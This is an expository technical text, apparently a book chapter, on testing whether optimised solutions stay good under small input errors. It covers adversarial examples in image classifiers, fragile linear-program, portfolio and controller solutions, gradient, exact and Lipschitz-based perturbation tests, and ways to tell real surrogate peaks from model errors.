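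Random errors practically never approach the worst case. With 10,000 equal weights, even a fall half as large as the worst case is 50 standard deviations from the average. A solution can therefore be safe against the ordinary variation of a production line but very vulnerable to an opponent who chooses all the changes together.

At a smooth peak of the surrogate, f̂ has no linear term, so the weights in this argument are the slopes of the true function, which are missing from the surrogate. Losses from curvature also add up across inputs. If each of n inputs is off by ε, the solution is ε√n away from x̂. For 10,000 settings that are each off by 0.01, that distance is 1. If the curvature is λ in every direction, the resulting loss is ½λnε², whether the errors are random or chosen to do harm.

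Image classifiers are the best-known example of many small changes adding up. In *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, Bouchet and Vidal (2025) start with a photograph of a Samoyed dog that ResNet18, a standard image network, labels correctly with 88% confidence. The image consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and Bouchet and Vidal change each one by at most 0.01. The picture looks the same, but the network now labels it a crane with nearly 100% confidence. For a linear score with that many equal weights, the worst change would shift the score 388 times as much as a typical random change of the same size.

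Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up, whereas earlier explanations had relied on the networks' nonlinearity. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which is the worst change in the derivation above.

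Tanay and Griffin replied in 2016 that the formal argument was unconvincing, because the score itself can also grow with the number of pixels, and that some linear classifiers do not have the problem. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that the problem arises instead because networks rely on patterns that do predict the label in the data but that a small change can reverse. The √n result holds despite these objections, but it only compares a coordinated change with a random one. Whether the coordinated change is large enough to alter a label depends on the trained weights.

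An attack on a network and a search over a surrogate are much the same computation. Both look for a change to the input that pushes the model's output in a chosen direction, and both can use the model's gradient to find it. Bouchet and Vidal therefore use a standard attack algorithm on a trained network to find a nearby input with a better output. They alternate this with steps of a direct search, which tries points without using gradients and is guaranteed to approach a local optimum eventually. In their experiments on three problems, the attack steps were unreliable alone, but the combination was faster than the standard gradient-free methods and just as reliable.

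The goal of optimising over a learned model is to maximise a function of the network's output, so any gain in that output counts as progress. If the network is a surrogate for a chemical reactor, an adversarial attack step may have found better operating conditions. It may also have found conditions for which the network wrongly predicts good performance, much as an image classifier can mistake a dog for a crane. The network's output would look equally good in both cases.

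### Large terms that cancel

The worst-case change to a linear score depends on the sizes of its terms, not on their total. If large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, a tiny relative error in each term can change the score by much more than the score itself.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for large effects from small changes in 90 problems from NETLIB, a collection researchers use to test solvers. In a linear program, the objective and all the constraints are linear in the decision variables. The solution is normally at a corner of the allowed region, where several constraints are tight.

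PILOT4, one of the 90, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The lecture slides *Linear Optimization Problem, its Data and Structure* examine constraint 372, which requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. Its coefficients, such as −8.598819 and −84.644257, probably describe some technological process, and nobody is likely to know them to more than three or four digits. If each of these coefficients can be wrong by up to 0.1%, the sum at the solver's solution can fall short of the requirement by 104.9, or about 450% of the required value. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the shortfall is at least 150% of the required value in 18% of cases.

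The solution's own numbers explain this. One term contributes 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, which leaves the required 23. An error of 0.1% in each of the seven terms, all in the unlucky direction, comes to 104.9. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey gives the error as 0.01%, but these numbers produce a 450% violation only at 0.1%.)

The percentage may overstate how serious the failure is. If the constraint describes a flow of material, the plan has a deficit of about 82 units where it needed a surplus of 23, on a flow of 105,000. Some plants could cover that from stock, but if the constraint protects a pressure vessel, for example, any deficit might be unacceptable.

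For the study of all 90 problems, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. They changed the remaining coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints:

| Largest violation, relative to the required value | Problems out of 90 |
|---|---|
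| More than 50% | 13 |
| More than 100% | 6 |

The worst case was PILOT4, where one constraint was violated by 210,000%. The rule for deciding which coefficients are uncertain is a guess based on how the numbers look, and most of the problems had no violation above 50%. Still, one problem in seven did, which is a lot for errors of one part in ten thousand. The fragility was mostly avoidable, because solutions protected against errors of 0.1% never lost more than 1% of the objective. The solver had returned a fragile corner solution when a sturdier solution of nearly the same value was available.

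Implementation errors can do the same damage. If a variable x is implemented as (1 + ξ)x, the effect on a linear constraint is the same as changing its coefficient from a to (1 + ξ)a. In the slides' example, an engineer chooses weights for the ten elements of an antenna so that their combined signal matches a target pattern. The optimal design misses the target by at most 0.059 at any angle. With random errors of up to 0.01% in the weights, the largest miss is 5.7 on average over 100 trials, and 14 in the worst trial. For such small errors to cause a miss of 14, the absolute values of the elements' contributions at some angle must add up to about 140,000, although the target never exceeds about 1. A design made to tolerate errors of 1% misses by at most 0.0815, so the added robustness seems well worth the small loss of accuracy.

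### When the solution itself jumps

In the NETLIB study the solution stayed fixed while the data changed. Solving the problem again with the new data may give a very different solution of nearly equal value, as with the two drug regimens.

Solutions on a smooth peak can also move a long way if the peak is flat. If new data add a slope s to a peak of curvature λ, the maximum moves by s/λ, and the old input is s²/2λ below the new maximum. Suppose new data add a slope of 0.4 megapascals per degree to the kiln's surrogate. The narrow peak at 1,240 °C moves by half a degree, and the broad one at 1,180 °C moves by five degrees. The old temperatures are then 0.1 and 1 megapascals below the new maxima, respectively. Poor temperature control matters much less at the broad peak, but that peak's location is more sensitive to the data.

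A small change in estimated returns can greatly change which assets an optimised investment portfolio holds. In mean-variance optimisation, an investor uses estimates of assets' average returns, and of how those returns vary together, to choose how much of each asset to hold. Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found that a "surprisingly small" increase in one asset's average return removed half the securities from the portfolio in their computations with a ban on negative holdings. The portfolio's expected return and risk hardly changed.

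*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) gives a formula for one such portfolio, the mix with the highest ratio of expected excess return to risk. Its weights are

Σ⁻¹μ / c

where μ lists the expected excess returns, Σ is the matrix of their covariances, and c is the sum of the entries of Σ⁻¹μ. An error in μ reaches the weights multiplied by 1/c, and the paper blames large allocation errors on c often being small. That is only part of the explanation, because the error is also multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which is large when two assets are close substitutes.

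For example, two funds might each have an expected excess return of 8% a year and a risk (standard deviation) of 20%, with a correlation of 0.98. The best mix is half of each. If the estimated return of one fund rises to 8.1%, the best mix becomes 81% of that fund and 19% of the other. Here c is about 2, so dividing by it makes the error smaller, and the amplification comes from Σ⁻¹. Keeping the even split would give a ratio of return to risk only 0.2% below the best, which fits Best and Grauer's result.

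*The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes a literature that finds errors in expected returns far more damaging than errors in covariances. The result above is compatible with this finding because real errors are much larger than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty years of data on the two funds would leave a standard error of about 0.9 points in the difference between their average returns. If the investor estimates one fund's expected return at 8.9% when both are really 8%, the formula recommends holding 314% of the portfolio in that fund and −214% in the other, by selling borrowed shares. The true ratio of return to risk is then 12% below the best possible. If negative holdings were banned, the investor would put everything in one fund, and the ratio would be only 0.5% below the best. Best and Grauer found that a portfolio's mean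 and variance could be extremely sensitive when the only constraint was the budget.

### The dispute over optimal controllers

A controller is a rule that reads measurements from a machine and adjusts it, for example to keep an object suspended under a magnet. Engineers often find the rule by optimisation. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) showed with examples that several standard design methods, including ones meant to produce robust controllers, can give a controller for which an extremely small change to its coefficients makes the whole system unstable. For one magnetic suspension, the paper's measure implied that the coefficients could change by only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent before the system became unstable.

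In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998), Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known and that the examples were poorly chosen. He also argued that a designer could fix it by changing the optimisation criterion or the way the controller is built. Keel and Bhattacharyya disputed all three points in a reply published alongside.

Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, later recalculated how far every coefficient could change, as a percentage of its own size, before the system became unstable:

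| Example | Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000021% | 0.0377% |
| 2 (not an optimal design) | 7.21% | 11.17% |
| 3 | 1.16% | 4.34% |
| 4 (magnetic suspension) | 0.000000000000146% | 6.58% |
| 6 | 0.00037% | 0.98% |

The enormous difference in example 4 comes from how the original measure defines a small change. It divides the length of the shortest destabilising change by the length of the whole list of coefficients. Some of these coefficients are around 10¹⁷, but one is only 1,468, and the shortest destabilising change lowers that one by about 1,179, or 80%. Because 1,179 is tiny compared with the largest coefficients, an 80% change to one coefficient registers as a tiny change to the whole list.

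Example 1 is still fragile after the recalculation, since a tolerance of 0.0377% is very tight for physical components. Mäkilä found small errors in its coefficients, but the corrected controller still tolerates changes of only 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio attribute this fragility to the design goal, which was to let the amplification in the control loop rise as far as possible before the system became unstable. The optimiser found a design that allowed a rise by a factor of 3.5. The goal did not cover falls in amplification, however, and with the original controller a fall of less than 0.1% was enough to make the system unstable. When they optimised a margin that covers rises, falls and timing errors together, the permitted rise dropped to a factor of about 1.5, but every coefficient could change by up to 14.2%.

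## How to run a perturbation test

A perturbation test measures how much a solution's value falls when its input changes within a chosen set. The tester decides what to change and by how much, picks a measure of the damage, and looks for damaging changes. Most tests use the surrogate, so they measure the predicted fall. Evaluating a few of the worst inputs found with the oracle will give the true fall there.

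### Choosing the perturbation set

The tester should first list the quantities that vary in use. These usually include the decision, because machines don't match their settings exactly, and any contextual inputs to the surrogate, such as humidity. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) separates changes at the time of use from changes to the training data, and recommends trying several strengths and types of change. Changes to the training data require a new fit and a new search, so a separate test below covers them.

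The size of the perturbation should match the error expected in the application. For a machine setting, this is the manufacturing tolerance, and for a measured quantity, it is the spread of repeated measurements. If a recipe's amounts are rounded to the nearest gram, each should be perturbed by up to half a gram.

Inputs in different units need scaling. Suppose the ceramics firm's kiln can be off by 10 °C in temperature and 6 minutes in firing time. In an unscaled distance, one degree and one minute count equally. If the firm divides each change by its tolerance, so that u₁ = δ₁/10 and u₂ = δ₂/6, a change of 1 in either scaled input equals that input's full tolerance.

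If every input can reach its limit at the same time, the right set is a box, with |uᵢ| ≤ ε for each input. If the errors are independent and there are many inputs, they are very unlikely to all reach their limits together, and a ball (a limit on the overall length of u) is more realistic. The ball's radius has to grow with the number of inputs. With 50 independent normal errors, measured in standard deviations, the overall length is usually about 7, and a radius of 8.2 covers 95% of cases. Setting the radius to ε = 2, to mean "two standard deviations", would leave out almost every error that occurs.

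Errors can also move together. Suppose a kiln has two heating zones, each with an error of standard deviation 5 °C, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both zones depend on one sensor. Both zones will often run 5 °C hot, but one will hardly ever run 5 °C hot while the other runs 5 °C cold. The following set allows for this, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε²

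On this scale the first change has size 1.03 and the second has size 4.47, so a test with ε = 2 includes only the first.

The tester should remove perturbed inputs that cannot occur. For example, the ingredients of a glaze add up to 100%, so their percentages cannot all rise at once. Inputs that can occur but violate a requirement belong in the set and count as failures, such as a dosing error that takes a patient over the toxicity limit.

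For a sequence, such as a protein, the natural unit of change is a single edit. A protein of 100 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, has 1,900 variants with one substitution, so a program can score them all and find the exact worst case. There are about 1.8 million variants with two substitutions and 1.1 billion with three, so scoring every variant soon becomes impractical. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses a similar growth in combinations for image classifiers, where a few pixels can change to any value. It proved robustness in 99.8% of the candidate cases with three changed pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five, mostly with a limit of half an hour per case.

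### Choosing a measure

Suppose the firm's surrogate has a simple form near its optimum:

f̂ = 100 − 20 max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 0.5) − 6 max(0, −u₁ − u₂)

The predicted strength is 100 megapascals at the chosen setting. It falls slowly if the firing is too cool or too short, but quickly if the firing is more than slightly too hot or too long. Four measures of fragility are common. Here the set is the full tolerance box (ε = 1), and for the average and the probability we assume that the two errors are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range.

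- Worst-case loss is f̂(x̂) minus the lowest value in the set. The lowest value is 70, with both errors at their upper limits, so the loss is 30.
- Average loss is f̂(x̂) minus the mean value over the set, which is 4.8 here.
- Failure probability is the chance of falling below a threshold. For a threshold of 80, it is 3.1%.
- Critical ε is the size of the smallest change that causes a failure. For the same threshold it is 0.75, or three quarters of the tolerance.

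The choice of measure can change which solution looks better. A second solution that lost 15 megapascals after any change would have half the worst-case loss of the first but three times the average loss, and it would never fall below 80. A firm that sells thousands of cheap tiles might reasonably use the average. The worst case matters more if one failure could injure someone or if an opponent chooses the change. The critical ε is useful when nobody knows the tolerance, because the firm can compare the two once it does.

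### Plotting loss against ε

A test at a single ε can mislead about both the size of the worst-case loss and the change that causes it, so the tester should calculate the loss for a range of ε values, from well below the tolerance to perhaps twice it, and plot the curve. In the kiln example, the worst-case loss is the larger of 12ε and 40ε − 10. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the tolerance, the loss is 3, and the worst change is to fire too cool. At the full tolerance, ε = 1, it is 30, and the worst change is to fire too hot.

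The ranking of image classifiers can also depend on the chosen perturbation size, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plotted how the share of images that a model still classifies correctly changes with ε, for models trained to resist attacks. The curves for different models can cross. Moving ε away from a popular benchmark's standard value shifted 17 models for one set of images by at least five places in the ranking.

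The curve means little without a comparison, and a good one is the same curve for ordinary good inputs, such as the 50 inputs in the dataset with the best measured values. This comparison favours x̂ when ε is small, because the surrogate is level at a smooth peak but usually slopes at an ordinary input. A tiny change therefore lowers the prediction less at the peak, however narrow the peak is. For example, the kiln's narrow predicted peak at 1,240 °C loses 0.4ε² megapascals for an error of ε degrees, while an ordinary input on a slope of 1 megapascal per degree loses about ε. The peak looks sturdier for errors below 2.5 °C, but at 10 °C it loses 40 megapascals and the ordinary input loses about 10. Average losses are fairer for small ε, because equal and opposite errors on a slope cancel out.

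The critical ε gives a simpler comparison. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn) studies how this distance is distributed across many inputs to a network. If x̂ has a smaller critical ε than 48 of the 50 good inputs, it is unusually fragile. For this comparison, "failure" should mean that the prediction drops by a fixed amount, such as 10 megapascals, because the good inputs start from lower predictions than x̂.

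### Random sampling

The simplest way to compute these measures is to draw n perturbations from the distribution of real errors and evaluate f̂ at each one. The mean of the losses estimates the average loss, with a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √n. The share of trials below the threshold estimates the failure probability.

If no trial fails, the failure probability may still be above zero, but it is probably small. With a true failure probability of p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So if there are no failures in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that

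p ≤ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and thirty real firings without a failure would give a limit of about 10%. With exactly one failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The limit does not depend on the number of inputs. Sampling needs no gradient, so it also works for tree models and for the oracle itself.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) combines sampling with a local robustness check to give a guarantee for a whole classifier, again with a sample size that does not depend on the number of inputs. But the guarantee requires samples from the data distribution. A surrogate optimum is not a random draw from that distribution, so the guarantee does not show whether x̂ is robust.

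Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. In the kiln example, the lowest value is 70, but 100 random trials have a 46% chance of never finding a value below 75. The chance of missing such low values is much higher when there are more inputs.

Each ε on the plot also needs its own sample. With 50 inputs, only 0.5% of points drawn uniformly from a ball are less than 90% of the radius from its centre, so samples from a large ball contain almost no information about smaller changes.

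### Gradient search

A gradient search looks for the worst case directly. The usual version is projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the set.
2. Compute the gradient of f̂ at x̂ + δ.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that lowers f̂. For a box, the usual step changes every input by the same amount, each in its own harmful direction.
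4. If δ has left the set, move it back to the nearest point inside. For a box, this means cutting each change back to its limit. For a ball, it means shrinking δ to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times, and keep the lowest value found along the way.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the lowest value overall.

Step 4 is called projection. It takes little computation for boxes and balls, but can take a lot when the limits on the network's output are complicated. In *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues handle such limits with a penalty that grows without bound as the search approaches them.

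The random start is essential when testing an optimum. The gradient is zero at a smooth peak, so a search that starts at x̂ never moves and reports no loss. In the kiln example, 22% of random starts are on a flat part of the surrogate and don't move either. Another 50% lead to the cool corner of the box, where the value is 88, and only 28% reach the true minimum of 70. With ten starts, the chance of missing the minimum is about 4%.

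If the search finds a value of 70, the surrogate's worst-case value is at most 70, but failing to find a lower value doesn't prove that none exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can appear robust because the search is too weak, because the optimisation is poorly conditioned (very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others), or because the model hides useful gradients.

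In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) give the best direct evidence of how close these searches come to the exact answer. They trained 18 small image classifiers, half on handwritten digits and half on small colour photographs. For about 2,250 images from each dataset, they ran six attacks plus simple random noise and recorded the shortest distance they found to an image with a different label. They then computed the exact shortest distance with a mixed-integer solver. On average, the attacks' distance was 4.09% too long for the digits and 2.21% for the photographs.

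A faster version of the attacks did about as well, with errors of 4.65% and 2.04%, and took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. The errors were regular enough that a linear correction would remove most of them.

This is encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters. The averages also leave out the 12% of digit cases and 16% of photograph cases that the exact solver could not finish, and the attacks may do worse on those.

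More recent work tests larger models but has no exact answers to compare with. Scionis and colleagues put together a set of attacks with a budget of 4,000 passes through the model. For perturbations limited by straight-line length, the set matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on 12 of 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. They measured success against the best result from a large pool of attacks, so a weakness common to the whole pool would not be detected.

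Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed how badly a gradient search can fail. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept the 206 planted mistakes that survived both AutoAttack and a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The inputs had only 10 to 75 numbers, so the size of the space does not explain the failure. In the two networks they examined, the mistakes were in very shallow pockets, on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly. No one is trying to hide the failures of an ordinary surrogate, so I would trust Marro and Lombardi's figures more as a guide to typical performance. But a search that finds no failures still does not prove that there are none.

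### Exact search

An exact search can prove that nothing worse exists. For a network of ReLU units, which output a = max(0, v) for an input v, the tester can write the whole network as a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose v is always between a negative number A and a positive number B. Then each unit needs one variable z that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

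a ≥ 0, a ≥ v, a ≤ Bz, a ≤ v − A(1 − z)

These constraints force a = v if z = 1 and a = 0 if z = 0. The solver then minimises f̂ over the perturbation set.

The kiln surrogate has two such units, so there are four on-off patterns. With both units off, the value is 100. With only the overheating unit on, the lowest value is 70, and with only the other unit on, it is 88. The two units cannot both be on. The solver has now covered all four patterns, so 70 is the exact worst-case value. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes similar methods for tree ensembles, which a gradient search cannot handle.

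Often the tester only needs to know whether the solution can fail. If the firm requires at least 65 megapascals, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a lower value or proves that there is none. Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a tutorial from a maker of optimisation software, does this for a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 100 ReLU units. The pixel changes can total at most 5, and the solver maximises the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. After about two seconds it found an image for which this difference was 9.4, which proves that the classifier can fail. Finding the exact worst case would have taken longer, since the solver had so far proved only that the largest possible difference was at most 488.

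Exact search can become slow because k undecided units allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any harmful change exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A smaller ε speeds up the search because many units then stay on or off throughout the set and need no z. More copies of the network slow it down. Zeng and colleagues tried to adjust 500 water samples at once with a network of 64 layers. The exact encoding grew from 500 variables to 5.9 million, and the solver had not finished after two hours. Testing one solution is a much smaller problem because it needs only one copy of the network.

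The main evidence on current tools comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which describes 60,000 checks of six image classifiers with the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 5.0% of all checks and 14.3% of those on the hardest network did not finish. The networks' developers had trained them to be provably robust, and an ordinary network of the same size could well be harder to check.

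A proof can also be wrong because of a bug in the verifier. Zhou and colleagues used their planted mistakes to test four well-known verifiers and found that three certified some unsafe networks as safe. Two of the three used the same package, which made a wrong assumption about one type of layer. Its developers have since fixed the error. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, and the winner did so once. The tester should therefore run a gradient search as well, because finding a failure that the solver has ruled out would show that the solver or its encoding is wrong.

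Rounding can also put a solver's worst input slightly outside the allowed set. Earlier editions of the competition accepted such counterexamples, so one tool could correctly prove a network safe while another received credit for breaking it. The 2026 rules require the input to be inside the set, with no tolerance. A tester can apply the same rule by checking the solver's worst input against the limits and then running the original surrogate on it.

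### Bounds from steepness

The cheapest guarantee comes from the surrogate's Lipschitz constant L, its maximum steepness:

f̂(x̂ + δ) ≥ f̂(x̂) − Lε

For a neural network, the tester can compute a valid L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. This takes seconds, but the result is often far too pessimistic. In the kiln example, the first layer can double a change, because the two errors add. The second can multiply it by 26, the sum of its weights, 20 and 6. That gives L = 52 and a guaranteed value of only 48, although the true worst case is 70. The guarantee is too low because the method assumes that both kinds of damage occur at once, which is impossible. The problem gets worse with depth, because the layers' errors multiply. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, L is 58 times too high.

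A somewhat tighter method tracks each unit's possible range through the network. The overheating unit can output at most 1.5 and the other at most 2, so the value is at least 100 − 30 − 12 = 58. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start with tighter bounds of this kind and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that a loose bound can reject a robust input, while an attack such as a gradient search can miss a real failure. If the gradient search finds 70 megapascals and the range method guarantees 58, the true worst case is somewhere from 58 to 70. That is enough for a firm that needs 50, but a firm that needs 65 has to run the exact search. The tester should not estimate L from the steepest slope in a sample, because the sample may have missed a steeper one.

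### Solving the problem again

The tests so far have kept the solution and the surrogate fixed. Two more tests check whether a slightly different start would have led to a different solution.

For the first, the tester adds random errors to the measured values, about as large as the measurement noise, then refits the surrogate and searches again with the same settings. If the new surrogate is f̂′ and its optimum is x̂′, the tester records two numbers:

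distance moved = ‖x̂′ − x̂‖

loss from keeping the old solution = f̂′(x̂′) − f̂′(x̂)

The distance should be in units of tolerance, or in edits for a sequence. The tester repeats this perhaps 50 times and looks at the spread. If the uncertain number is a limit in a constraint, the tester only needs to search again, without refitting.

The farm that tried fertiliser doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 shows why this test is necessary. Suppose it fits a parabola instead of a straight line. With exact measurements, the parabola matches the true gain, 10x − x², and peaks at the right dose of 5. An error of 0.2 in the dose then reduces the gain by only 0.04, so the solution easily passes an ordinary perturbation test. Now suppose each measured gain has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient of x² in the refitted curve is −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the slope in the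 middle of the data stays the same, a coefficient of −0.5 gives a recommended dose of 8.5, and a coefficient of −1.5 gives 3.8. In about 12% of refits, the recommended dose is the maximum of 10, where the true gain is zero.

The second number can overstate the loss from keeping the old solution. It can never be negative, because x̂′ has the highest prediction on f̂′, and selection error inflates it. For example, the refit that recommends 8.5 predicts a loss of 6.1 from keeping the old dose of 5, but switching to 8.5 would actually cut the gain from 25 to about 13. A fairer method is to score both solutions on a third surrogate that wasn't used to choose either of them, fitted to another perturbed copy of the data.

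For the second test, the tester keeps the data the same, retrains the surrogate with, say, 20 different random seeds, then repeats the search on each retrained surrogate and records the same numbers. Before retraining, it helps to run the search on the original surrogate from several starting points. If x̂ already moves a long way, the cause is the search stopping on different peaks, not the retraining.

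If retraining takes too much compute, the tester can add small random changes to the model's weights instead. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) defines a model's sensitivity as the chance that such noise changes its expected output by more than a set amount, α. The result depends heavily on α and the size of the noise. If α is large and the noise is small, every model appears stable. Adding noise is also only a rough substitute for retraining, because retraining can produce completely different weights.

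Both tests use random changes, so they do not find the worst case. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) computes the exact worst effect of changes to the training data, but so far only for small linear models.

### Common mistakes

Four mistakes are easy to make, and most of them make a solution look safer than it is.

- Treating a random test as a worst-case test. Two hundred random trials without a failure show that the failure probability is probably below 1.5%. They put no limit on the worst case, which can be larger than a typical random loss by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs.
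- Using one arbitrary ε. Image researchers often use 8/255 of the brightness range, which has no meaning for a kiln. The tester should write down the real tolerance before seeing any results, since it is tempting afterwards to pick a size that the solution survives.
- Ignoring constraints. Optimal solutions are often at a limit, so about half of the random changes to that input may fall outside the allowed range. If the code quietly moves them back to the limit, half of the trials do not change that input at all, and the average loss comes out too low.
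- Trusting a gradient search that has stalled. The worst-case loss can never shrink as ε grows, because the larger set contains the smaller one, so a curve that dips is proof of a failed search. The search has also failed if random sampling finds a larger loss. If doubling the number of steps and restarts changes the answer noticeably, the original search was too short.

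## How to tell a narrow peak from a model error

Even a perturbation test that avoids these mistakes can pass a worthless solution, because it only measures the surrogate's predictions. A large fall in the predicted score may mean that the true peak is narrow or that the peak exists only in the model, and a small fall may mean that the true peak is broad or that the model is wrong over a broad area.

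### Four peaks

Suppose the input is a single number and the surrogate is the sum of four well-separated bumps. Each has the shape of a normal curve, so at a distance d from its centre the prediction is

h exp(−d² / 2w²)

where h is the height and w is the width. Bumps A and B are real, and the true function has exactly the same shape there. C and D are false, and the true value near them is about zero. The input can be off by up to ε = 0.2.

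| Peak | Height | Width | True value at the centre | Predicted worst case | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.1 | about 0 | 0.162 | about 0 |
| D | 1.1 | 1 | about 0 | 1.078 | about 0 |

The nominal search picks C, which is worthless. A perturbation test on the surrogate would flag C, because it loses 86% of its predicted value. But B also loses 86%, since the share lost depends only on ε and the peak's width. A and D both lose 2%. A tester who rejects every solution that loses more than half its predicted value would reject B along with C and pass D.

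A robust search over the surrogate picks D, which is also worthless. Changing ε doesn't help, because the search picks C when ε is below about 0.04 and D when it is above that, and never picks A or B. B is the right choice if the input can be kept within 0.067 of its setting, and A is the right choice otherwise.

Another measure of fragility would not help either, because a test run only on the surrogate measures the shape of its predictions, not their accuracy. At any given distance from the centre, the prediction for C is 1.2 times the prediction for B, and the prediction for D is 1.375 times the prediction for A, so the false peak in each pair has the better worst case and the better average.

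A narrow peak is evidence of a model error only if someone knows how smooth f is. An engineer who is sure that strength cannot change much over a distance of 0.1 can reject C without a test, but cannot reject D this way. The location of the data also helps. If the nearest measurement is 0.3 away from a peak of width 0.1, the data contain almost no information about that peak, so the predicted peak is largely a guess.

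### Evaluating the peak with the oracle

One true evaluation at x̂ returns the predicted value for the real peaks, A and B, and about zero for the false ones, C and D. A second evaluation at a distance of 0.2 from x̂ then distinguishes A from B, returning 0.784 for A and 0.135 for B.

The tester should start at the centre because the true and false peaks differ most there. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the prediction of 1.2 at the centre of C is four standard deviations from the true value. At a distance of 0.2 from the centre, the prediction is 0.162, and the tester would need to average about 55 measurements to see the error as clearly as with one measurement at the centre.

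A bad result at x̂ doesn't always mean the peak is false, because the trial has implementation error too. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, 41% of trials at B return less than half the predicted value, and the tester might reject a real peak. The tester can avoid this by recording the setting the machine actually reached and comparing the result with the prediction for that setting.

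The surrogate may also have put a real peak in slightly the wrong place. If its version of B were 0.2 too far to the right, the oracle would return 0.135 at x̂ and 1.0 at a point 0.2 to the left. It is therefore worth evaluating a few neighbours even after a bad result at x̂. With 50 inputs, though, a few neighbours cover very few of the possible directions, so they can easily miss both a displaced peak and a steep fall.

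The oracle can be wrong as well, as when the autonomous laboratory misidentified some of its new crystals.

### Scores from other models

True evaluations may take too many resources to run on every candidate, so testers often look at other models' predictions first. The check that takes the fewest resources is to measure disagreement within an ensemble. If C is an accident of one random seed, nine models trained with other seeds will predict about zero there, and the average over all ten will be only 0.12.

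This check detects only errors that differ between models. Write the error of model m at x̂ as s + rₘ, where s is shared by all the models and rₘ is specific to model m. The spread of the predictions depends only on rₘ. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of σ and the shared part accounts for 80% of their variance. The models then differ by about 0.45σ, but the error of their average is at least 0.89σ, however many models the ensemble contains. If D comes from a batch of bad measurements that every model learned from, all ten may predict 1.1 and the spread will be close to zero.

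The models in an ensemble can agree perfectly about a false peak, and they can also disagree strongly about a real one. Suppose the evidence for B is a single measurement. If the tester trains each model on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, about 37% of the resamples will leave that measurement out. Models trained on those resamples will predict about zero at B, while the others predict about 1, even if the peak is real.

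A stronger check is to score x̂ with a second model, called the control model, trained on separate data. If the two models' errors are independent, this control score has no selection error, because the search never used the control model. The selection error comes back if the tester scores 100 candidates with the control model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Models trained on separate halves of the data can still share errors. If a faulty thermometer read 10 °C high throughout the experiments, both halves contain the same mistake. Both models may also lack data in the same region, or use an input description that omits something important. Data from another laboratory would be better than a random half of the same dataset. Splitting the data also makes both models less accurate, and only one of them will show a real peak that depends on a single measurement.

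### The dispute over molecule generators

The best-known use of control scores is in drug design. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) studied programs that search for molecules with high predicted activity against a biological target. They split each of three small public datasets in half. On the first half they trained two random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) with different random seeds, and on the other half they trained a third. Each forest scores a molecule by the share of its trees that predict the molecule is active.

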